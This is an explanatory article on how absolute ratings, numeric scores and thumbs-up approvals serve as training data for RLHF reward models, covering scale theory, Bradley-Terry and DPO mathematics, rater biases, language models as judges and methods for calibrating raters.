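# Absolute ratings, numeric scores and binary approval as data for learning rewards

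## Ratings, approvals and comparisons as training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, which no formula defines but people can usually recognise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numeric reward. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

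An absolute rating is a judgement of one output on its own, given as a number or a labelled grade. Familiar examples are school marks, hotel stars and the thumb icons under a chatbot's answer. A comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Comparisons are more common in RLHF, and most of its standard mathematics assumes them.

### One prompt, two answers, four judgements

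Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is "Ten to twelve minutes, then straight into cold water." Answer B is "About ten minutes, though it depends on the egg." A rater, meaning whoever gives the judgement, might respond in any of these ways:

| Kind of judgement | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Likert score, 1 to 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Numeric grade, 0 to 100 | 92 | 71 |
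| Binary approval | thumbs-up | thumbs-up |
| Comparison | better | worse |

A rater giving a Likert score picks one of a few ordered grades, usually five or seven, which often have labels such as "poor" or "strongly agree". Strictly, a single question of this kind is a Likert item and a Likert scale is a collection of them, but work on language models mostly ignores the distinction. A numeric grade works the same way with much finer steps, and binary approval is an absolute rating with only two values. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists stars, ten-point scores and yes/no verdicts together under "rating".

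Comparisons can also allow ties or have raters record how much better the preferred answer is. The second format looks like a Likert score but still compares two answers. Ranking four answers from best to worst is equivalent to making six pairwise comparisons.

Each format loses some information. The two thumbs-up in the table don't show that the rater thinks A is better. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF, describes this as a general weakness of ratings, which separate outputs of similar quality badly because the rater never sees them side by side. The comparison shows that A is better, but not how good either answer is. It would be the same if both answers were excellent, or if both were dangerous and A slightly less so.

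### Latent quality

Statisticians usually treat a grade as a rough reading of something that the rater does not report directly. They assume that an output has a latent quality, an unobserved value on a continuous line, and that a judgement reflects this value with some noise. Thresholds cut the line into segments, one for each grade. If $q$ is the latent quality, $\tau_k$ the threshold between grade $k$ and the next one up, and the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

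$$P(\text{grade above } k) = \sigma(q - \tau_k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Binary approval is the case with a single threshold, where a thumbs-up becomes more likely the further an answer's quality lies above the threshold.

An item's rating depends heavily on where the thresholds lie. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, simulated this for ratings of words and pictures in psychology. They passed identical latent values through five different sets of thresholds on a five-point scale. A latent value of 2.5 became a 4 when the thresholds were evenly spaced, and a 3, 4 or 5 under the other sets. Real raters also differ in where they place their thresholds, so a strict and a lenient rater can give different grades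 to an answer they value equally.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The most important distinction for using grades as numbers is between ordinal and interval scales, which goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, only the order has meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps also mean equal differences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by one constant and adding another, preserves this property, but squaring the numbers does not.

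Likert scores guarantee only an order, but averaging them assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Suppose three raters score answer A as 4, 4, 4 and answer B as 3, 3, 5. The means are 4 and 3.67, so A ranks higher. Now suppose the raters reserve the top grade for something extraordinary, so 10 would represent it better than 5. Replacing the 5 with 10 preserves the order of the grades, but the means become 4 and 5.33, so B ranks higher. The medians are still 4 and 3. The scores themselves contain no evidence that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 3 to 4, as the original means assume.

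In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found that evaluations of text-generating systems often assume the steps of a rating scale are equal. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a justification. They also proved that mean ratings can rank two systems wrongly even when the steps are equal, because a coarse scale rounds. For example, if a rater rounds every latent value up to the next whole grade, a system that produces two texts worth 2.9 each receives two 3s, while a system that produces texts worth 2.1 and 3.1 receives a 3 and a 4. The second system has the higher mean score (3.5 against 3) but the lower mean quality (2.6 against 2.9). Such a reversal can happen only when the true gap is smaller than one step, which is usual when a developer compares a model with its slightly improved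 successor. Finer scales reduce the rounding error, which is one reason they recommend 0-to-100 grades.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a paper on automated evaluation, gives the example of two judges using a four-point scale, where one disagrees with a statement (2) and the other strongly agrees (4). The mean is 3 ("agree"), which neither judge chose.

Stevens thought that taking means of ordinal data was improper in the strict sense but often fruitful, and wrong only "to the extent that the successive intervals on the scale are unequal in size". Taylor and colleagues accept means for putting items in order, which is right in their basic model because every item there has the same amount of noise. (Answers A and B above would not fit that model well, since one has no spread at all.) Means are less reliable for measuring how far apart items are. Liddell and Kruschke,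 in work cited by *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables*, argue that treating grades as plain numbers can distort the size of effects and even reverse differences between groups. These distances matter when training on rewards, because a language model that maximises its average reward will score lower on some answers if that brings a larger gain on others, and the spacing of the grades determines which gains are larger.

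### Two ways to fit a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last stage has been replaced with a linear layer. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt $x$ and answer $y$ into a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers can fit that number to human judgements in two ways.

With absolute ratings they train the model to predict the score. If $s(x,y)$ is the rater's score, the simplest loss is the squared error:

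$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(x,y) - r(x,y))^2\big].$$

When several raters score the same answer, the prediction that minimises this loss is the mean of their scores, so training treats the steps between scores as equal. Xiao and Zhu warn that inconsistent scores from different experts can hurt such a model, and think the approach best suits tasks with plentiful and consistent annotations.

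With comparisons, developers need a formula that links two rewards to one choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

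This has the same shape as the formula for a thumbs-up, with the rival answer's reward in place of the rater's threshold. Training then maximises the probability of the choices that raters actually made. Writing $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained reward models on both scores and pairwise comparisons for the same task. They rescaled the scores from 1–7 to 0–1 before fitting the first kind of model. For the second, they had to discard every pair the rater had called equal, because the loss requires one item in each pair to be preferred.

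Because only the difference counts, comparisons leave the level of the rewards open. If answer A has reward 2 and answer B has reward 1, the model predicts that raters will choose A with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction. In general, for any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone,

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

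and every comparison probability for that prompt stays as it was. No quantity of comparisons within prompts can therefore determine $c(x)$. A score does pin it down: a model that predicts 102 for an answer with a score of 2 has made a large error.

### From rewards to a trained language model

In the last step of RLHF the language model under training, known as the policy $\pi$, learns to produce answers with high reward. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. Without the penalty the policy could wander into strange text on which the reward model's predictions are worthless, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective is

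$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

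The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A's probability is multiplied by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2$, about 7.39, and B's by 1. Dividing by $Z$, about 2.28, gives A a probability of about 0.65 and B about 0.35. Adding a constant to both rewards would multiply both factors and $Z$ by the same amount, so the policy would not change.

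Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this solution around. Solved for the reward, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implied reward: how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale. In the example it is about 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B. Neither equals the true reward, but the difference between them is 1, as it should be. The missing 0.41 is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference, so this term cancels, and one can fit the policy to comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The resulting method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\hat r(x,y)$ stand for the implied reward, computed with the current policy $\pi$ in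 place of $\pi^*$. DPO then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss with implied rewards in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and each answer has a predicted one-half chance of being chosen. Each training step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only between two answers to the same prompt, so it remains when there is a single rated answer, and estimating it takes a lot of computation.

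A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

### Who gives the ratings

Paid annotators work from instructions. Bansal and colleagues, for example, asked theirs to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgement. Users of a product have no such instructions, and the kind of data they produce depends largely on the interface. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily understood that thumbs rated whether an answer was helpful. They found a five-star scale too fine, with "too many shades of gray" as one put it, and were unclear about what it covered.

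*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, trained models to predict users' thumbs-up and used the predictions as additional scores for ranking sampled answers. It did not use them directly in reinforcement learning because of biases in when and why users vote. *WildReward* (2026) instead inferred ratings from users' reactions in real conversations. It sorted the reactions into five levels of satisfaction and discarded the ambiguous ones, which left about 186,000 examples for training reward models.

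Language models now do much of the rating. In 2023 Bansal and colleagues trained their reward models entirely on judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, because their human data was too small. These judgements included 24,600 absolute ratings. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) combines human and model input. A user reacts to an answer in ordinary words, and a language model converts the reaction into a grade of 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (needs adjusting) or 0 (wrong). The designers chose the spacing of these grades, with a middle gap three times as wide as the other two. Any training that treats the grades as plain numbers therefore treats them as an interval scale, as if the spacing had been measured.

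## How raters differ in their use of a scale

A rater effect is a systematic difference in scores that comes from the rater rather than the output. Unlike noise, it does not average out as one rater scores more outputs, because a strict rater is strict with all of them. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades, because people also use questionnaire scales differently. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review this work in *Response Styles in Survey Research* and distinguish eight response styles, which are tendencies to answer in certain ways regardless of the question's content.

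### The main effects

A severe rater scores the same outputs lower than other raters do, and a lenient rater scores them higher, but the gaps between the outputs' scores can be the same for both.

Raters differ in how widely they spread their scores. An extreme responder favours the top and bottom grades, while a midpoint responder stays near the middle. If one rater scores three answers 1, 3 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, both average 3, so neither is more lenient, but the first rater's scores cover twice the range.

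Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It can affect ratings when raters judge an answer by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about it. For a statement such as "this answer is accurate", acquiescence looks just like leniency. Adding the reverse statement, "this answer contains errors", distinguishes the two, because a lenient rater disagrees with it while an acquiescent rater agrees with both.

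A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of an output influences their scores for separate attributes. Someone who likes an answer's friendly tone may also score it high for accuracy without checking the facts. Leniency raises the scores of all outputs, whereas a halo effect raises all of an output's scores if the rater likes it and lowers them if the rater dislikes it.

Drift is a gradual change in the level or spread of a rater's scores during a session, as when a tired rater becomes stricter or starts giving everything a 3. Sequential dependence is the influence of the previous item on the current score. A mediocre answer may get a higher score after a terrible one (contrast), or a score close to the previous one (assimilation). Showing raters the same outputs in different random orders helps to distinguish the two effects, because drift depends on the position in the session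 and sequential dependence on the preceding item. It also prevents either effect from favouring the same outputs every time. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, shuffled the items for each of their 12 human raters to limit anchoring and fatigue.

### Offset and stretch

A simple model covers differences in level and spread. Let $q$ be an output's latent quality, measured so that an average output has $q = 0$. The score from rater $r$ is then

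$$s_r = \text{clip}\big(a_r + b_r\,q + \varepsilon\big).$$

The offset $a_r$ is the score the rater tends to give an average output, so it is high for lenient raters. The stretch $b_r$ is how many grades the score rises when quality rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The function "clip" moves any value outside the scale to the nearest end of the scale. On a scale of whole numbers, the rater also rounds.

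Offset and stretch determine where the rater's thresholds lie. Without noise, a rater who rounds to the nearest grade gives a grade above $k$ when

$$q > \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2} - a_r}{b_r}.$$

A larger offset moves every threshold down by the same amount, and a larger stretch moves the thresholds closer together. Li and colleagues use the special case where all raters have the same stretch, so a score is the sum of an item effect, a rater effect and noise.

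Suppose two raters score the same three answers from 1 to 5. Ignoring noise, rater A has an offset of 3, rater B has an offset of 5, and both have a stretch of 1:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent quality | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater A's score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater B's score without a ceiling | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater B's actual score | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |

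The raters have the same opinion of the answers, but pooling their scores equates A's best answer with B's worst. This does little harm if both raters score every answer, since the averages (3, 4 and 4.5) are still in the right order. It does more harm when each answer has only one rater. If A scores answer 3 and B scores answer 1, both answers get a 4, and a reward model trained on these scores learns that they are equally good. If A scores answer 3 and B scores answer 2, the worse answer gets the higher score.

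The ceiling causes a separate problem, because B gave answers 2 and 3 the same grade and we can't tell why from the scores. Perhaps B thought answer 3 was a full grade better but had no 6 to give. Or B may have a stretch of 0.7 and an offset of 4.7. B's values would then be 4, 4.7 and 5.4, which become the same scores of 4, 5 and 5 after rounding and clipping. The ceiling also makes B look less lenient than B is, since the two raters' means differ by 1.67 and their offsets by 2. Subtracting each rater's mean would make the scores more comparable, but it could not recover any difference B saw between answers 2 and 3.

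Binary approval has only two values, so raters cannot favor the midpoint or the extremes of the scale. They can still differ in severity. If A approves only of answers with a quality above 0.5 and B approves of any answer above −1.5, A approves of one answer in the table and B approves of all three.

The model cannot distinguish acquiescence from leniency unless the offset can change with the wording of the item. Modeling drift requires $a_r$ and $b_r$ to change over time, and a halo involves several scores for one output. Extreme responding may not be a uniform stretch, since some raters may use the middle grades normally and jump to the end of the scale once they feel strongly.

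### Evidence from surveys

Response styles can create correlations between unrelated things. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a study of consumers' attitudes by Baumgartner and Steenkamp. Health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which there is little reason to expect to be related, had a correlation of 0.28 in the raw scores and 0.02 after correction for response styles. Ethnocentrism's correlations with quality consciousness and environmental consciousness fell from 0.19 and 0.15 to about zero. Pairs of attitudes with a plausible link remained partly correlated. For example, the correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

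The offset model gives a rough sense of what these numbers mean. If two attitudes are unrelated and each person adds the same offset to both scores, then, when both scores have the same variance, their correlation equals the share of that variance due to the offsets:

$$\text{corr}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(a_r)}{\text{Var}(s)}.$$

If offsets were the only cause, they would make up about 15% to 28% of the variance in these data. That is a large share, but the figures come from consumer questionnaires and may not apply to ratings of text. Offsets can also look like halo effects. When many raters score answers for both accuracy and tone, lenient raters give high scores for both, so the pooled scores correlate even if no rater has a halo effect. An offset is constant for each rater, so it cannot produce a correlation within one rater's scores.

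Response styles are also fairly stable. The review cites studies in which acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding persisted over a year, and one in which acquiescence persisted over four years. *Response styles in factual items*, an analysis of an international survey of adult skills, found all three styles in answers to factual questions too, with a pattern across cultures similar to that for attitudes. Asking annotators about something factual, such as accuracy, may therefore not avoid these effects.

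Demographic information predicts an individual's response style poorly. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that some studies found more extreme responding among women, others found more among men, and others found no difference. In most studies, but not all, people with more education show weaker response styles. Language has a clearer effect. People who answer in a second language agree less, use the extremes less and use the midpoint more. A team that pools ratings from native and non-native speakers could mistake this difference in scale use for a difference in opinion.

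The design of the scale also affects how raters respond. In one of the reviewed experiments, labelling every point instead of only the endpoints reduced extreme responding but increased acquiescence, and so did adding a neutral midpoint. Evidence on the number of points is mixed. One group found less extreme responding as scales grew from four to seven points. Another found no change between five and eleven points, but found that midpoint responding emerged at nine or more. Raters may therefore not use all of a finer scale.

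### Crowd workers who rate one answer at a time

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose a topic and asked at least three questions about it, while the website recorded their mouse movements and used a webcam to track where they were looking. In the single-response condition, workers saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 5.

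The researchers then trained a model to predict the scores from question length, answer length, and the mouse and gaze data, but it explained only about 5% of the variance. They suggest that workers may lean towards high or low scores, which would be differences in offset. They also noticed that workers rarely changed their score within a session. If a worker gives every answer a 4, the scores don't show which answers were better.

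These results don't show how much of the problem came from the raters. The same chatbot answered all the questions in a session, so the answers may have been similar in quality. The researchers had also chosen widely used chatbots, whose answers usually contained no errors obvious to a newcomer to the topic.

To force workers to express a preference, the researchers asked them whether the current answer was better than the previous one. Workers preferred the current answer in 70% of cases. This could be sequential dependence, in which the newest answer has an advantage, but later answers may also have been more useful because they responded to follow-up questions. After the researchers balanced the two outcomes, a model using the mouse and gaze data predicted these preferences with 63% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

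### Language models as raters

Language models that act as raters tend to bunch their scores on a few values, often near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 models scored pairs of answers, one answer at a time. Earlier judgements had marked one answer in each pair as better, but several models gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. Bunching varies between model families. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much of the range from 1 to 10.

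Bunching produces ties. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each model's scores agreed with the preferences of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, first with ties counted as wrong and then with ties counted as right. The difference between the two counts is the share of ties. For two of the models this gives:

| Rater and scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Tie | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
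| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The finer scale broke many ties but helped the two models to different degrees. For Llama, agreement rose by 11 points and disagreement by 4, so the extra grades carried some information. For InternLM, both rose by about 17 or 18 points, as expected if ties were broken at random. Scores also varied between runs. When the researchers sampled ten scores for each answer, even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. When most answers lie within a grade or two of each other, a change of one grade matters a great deal.

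Small models can do worse than chance when scoring answers. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) had 13 models with at most about 8 billion parameters score four answers to each prompt separately. The best answer received the highest score 17.3% of the time, against 25% for random choice. The result was below chance because the researchers counted ties and unreadable outputs as errors. Counting only valid outputs raised it to 26.6%, so even usable scores contained little information about quality.

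A model's scores also depend on the range it is given, even after the scores are converted to a common scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score identical answers on different ranges, with everything else held fixed, and converted all the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. Across 12 ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score for the same answer on a range of 0 to 5. Such differences were more common for tasks that call for judgement, such as assessing writing (19.9%), than for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics (11.8%).

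The raw scores suggest a reason, which is that the model tends to give particular numbers wherever they fall on the scale. Offset and stretch cannot describe this well. On a range from 0 to 5, the model gave the maximum to 78.9% of answers, partly because many were correct solutions to mathematics problems. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave the same answers 7.0 most often, 58.5% of the time, apparently choosing a round number over the actual maximum. After conversion, a 7.0 is worth only 80 out of 100. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, its tendency to give 2.0 did little harm, because 2.0 is almost the maximum.

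Even commonly used score ranges give different results. Li and colleagues had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when scores agree exactly and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one set of scores is shifted or stretched. The average was 0.95 for judging whether text was toxic but 0.74 for open-ended answers, with 0.48 for the weakest model. Agreement between the average human and average model score was highest on 0 to 5 (0.85) and lowest on 0 to 10 (0.81), although for open-ended answers it was highest on 0 to 10.

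More capable models are usually less sensitive to the scale's range, with exceptions. Kim and colleagues compared 17 models on the ranges 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. A model with unstable scores can still judge answers well. For Gemma-3-4B, another small model, 88% of scores moved that far, yet it was still good at giving correct answers higher scores than wrong ones.

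The wording of the instructions can have a similar effect. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* tried two alternative prompts on the GPT-OSS models and averaged 64 scores for each solution. The prompts changed the level of the scores, but the rankings correlated above 0.9, so here the wording acted mostly like a change in offset or stretch. The test did not include the Qwen models, whose scores are bunched together and so rank the solutions less clearly. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, writing the instructions in Korean instead of English made GPT-5-mini's scores more sensitive to the range on most tasks.

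If one model rates every output with the same prompt and range, its offset applies equally to all of them. Some outputs can gain an unfair advantage if a developer changes the model, prompt or range partway through a dataset, or mixes model scores with human ones. In a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, people often gave the top score of 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5% of the time and mostly gave a 5 or 6.

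## Correcting scores for differences between raters

Calibration adjusts scores so that the same number means the same quality no matter who gave it. This is hard because a high average can come from a lenient rater or from good outputs, and the scores look the same either way. Any correction therefore needs an assumption about why raters' scores differ, and can make the scores worse if that assumption is false.

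### Means, z-scores and ranks

The simplest correction subtracts each rater's mean from their scores, which removes their offset. It works if raters differ only in offset and receive outputs of the same average quality. Offsets can be large. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), where evaluators scored reviews of conference papers, the variance of the evaluators' offsets was 43% to 46% of the variance in the reviews' quality.

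Standardising also divides by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, so that differences in stretch disappear too. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a score lies above or below the rater's own mean. Converting to ranks goes further and keeps only the order of each rater's scores. For raters A and B from the previous section, who scored the same three answers, the corrections give:

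| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: score | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Minus the mean | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z-score | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Rank from the bottom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater B: score | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Minus the mean | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Z-score | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rank from the bottom | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Standardising removes B's leniency, but it overcompensates because the ceiling squeezed B's scores together. One grade is now worth 2.12 for B and 1.22 for A, although both raters have the same stretch.

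Now suppose that B isn't lenient and uses the scale exactly as A does, but received three better answers, with qualities of 1, 2 and 2. B's scores are again 4, 5 and 5, with z-scores of −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71. B's worst answer is as good as A's best, yet its z-score is −1.41 and that of A's best is 1.22. B's worst answer even gets a lower z-score than A's worst, which is two units lower in quality. The raw scores were right, and the correction erased a real difference. Subtracting means or converting to ranks fails in the same way.

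If each rater scores many randomly assigned outputs, their averages are unlikely to differ much just because some raters got better outputs. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation, professional raters each scored the same number of passages from every system, so their averages should have been similar. The averages still differed from the overall mean by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English, more likely because of the raters than the passages. Chatbot users choose their own questions, so a user who seems generous may just ask easier ones. Even in a planned study, z-scores ignore which answers belong to the same question, as *ELQA* (2022), a study of answers to questions about English, points out.

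Small samples are another problem. If a rater gives only two scores and they differ, the z-scores are always −1 and 1, whether the scores were 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. A rater who gives every answer a 4 has a standard deviation of zero and therefore no z-scores. *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (2021) left out raters with fewer than 10 translations. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

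Giving every rater the same mean also implies trusting them all equally, according to *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). When raters score translations by marking errors, a severe rater may simply notice more of them. The paper therefore considers a correction that gives back some weight to raters who found more errors. Standardising can raise agreement between raters, as it has for translations, but higher agreement doesn't show that the real differences were preserved.

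Ranks need the weakest assumption about a rater's scale, which is only that a higher score means a better output, so they work even if the steps between grades are unequal. The price is that scores of 10, 11 and 100 become 1, 2 and 3, so a trivial difference counts as much as a huge one. (Quantile rewards, used in some training methods, apply a similar idea to the answers for one prompt.)

### The objection to averaging Likert scores

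Z-scores cannot correct for unequal steps in a rating scale, because they only shift and rescale the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a three-point scale on which an annotator sees the jump from 1 to 2 as larger than the jump from 2 to 3. The z-scores for the three grades are still evenly spaced.

Their objection to averaging goes beyond the steps of a Likert scale. They treat a score as a utility, the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but it can change which outcome has the highest average across people. Suppose one rater gives answers X and Y scores of 9 and 1 out of 100, and another gives them 30 and 80. Y has the higher average, 40.5 against 19.5. If the first rater had used more of the scale and given 90 and 10, X would have had the higher average,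 60 against 45. The scores don't show which pair reflects how strongly the first rater feels.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof by Craig Boutilier that such averages are meaningful if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give them the same two values. They suggest showing raters a reference for each end of the scale. This is feasible for translation, where a correct version exists, but not for stories or open conversation, where excellent answers can have little in common. They also object that z-scores might not work because scores may not follow a normal distribution. This objection seems weaker, because if two raters score the same outputs and differ only in offset and stretch, their z-scores match whatever the distribution.

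An average can also hide serious failures. A system that occasionally produces offensive text may be unusable even if its mean score is high.

One experiment collected five-point ratings of stories by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers expected five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Averaging the ratings produced only two of the five and placed the largest model's stories significantly above the human ones. All five appeared when annotators instead read samples from two systems and estimated how often they would prefer one system's output to the other's. The test depends on the expected results being right, and the second method evaluates whole systems without giving the score for a single answer that a reward model needs.

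### Estimating raters and outputs together

Instead of correcting each rater separately, one can fit a model to all the scores at once. The many-facet Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams marked by several examiners, describes the choice between neighbouring grades:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = q_n - \delta_i - \rho_r - \tau_k.$$

Here $q_n$ is the latent quality of output $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $i$, such as accuracy, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for grade $k$. Suppose the terms other than severity add up to 0.5. A rater with zero severity who is deciding between the two grades picks the higher one with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, about 62%. A rater with a severity of 1 picks it with probability $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 38%. Fitting the model means finding the qualities,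 difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the observed grades most probable.

This version assumes that raters differ only in severity. An ordered logit with rater-specific thresholds relaxes that assumption:

$$P(\text{grade above } k) = \sigma(q_n - \tau_{rk}).$$

A model with separate thresholds for each rater can describe a rater who avoids the ends of the scale, or one who treats the top grade as extraordinary. On a seven-point scale it needs six thresholds per rater, so it needs many scores from each. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), which compared answers from language models and human therapists, used a model with fewer parameters. The model shifted all the thresholds by a single amount for each participant and assumed that these shifts followed a normal distribution.

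Raters must share outputs for any of this to work. Suppose A scores answers 1 to 3 and B scores answers 4 to 6. For any constant $c$,

$$(q_n + c) - (\rho_B + c) = q_n - \rho_B,$$

so one can make all of B's answers better and B equally more severe without changing the probability of a single grade. If both also score answer 3, its quality must be the same for both, and the difference between their grades then shows the difference in severity. The overlap can be indirect: A and C are comparable if each shares outputs with B. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five raters per output, but warn that this is not enough if separate groups of raters score separate sets. In a large dataset a small common set can do the linking. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a collection of 50,070 social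 media comments whose hate speech scale rests on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a many-facet model with rater-specific thresholds to data from an early OpenAI project on summarising news. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources on four criteria, using a scale from 1 to 7. When ranked by raw mean score, the top two models had learned from example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above even the human-written summaries. One of them had received scores from a rater who was unusually severe and stayed near the middle of the scale.

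The new ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. The third-placed model had already moved up to second in a statistical analysis with no rater terms, so part of the change came from how the analysis treats grades. The researchers also fitted each source separately because they could not estimate a statistical model that included the source as a term, and separate fits may not share a common scale. They call the results a proof of concept.

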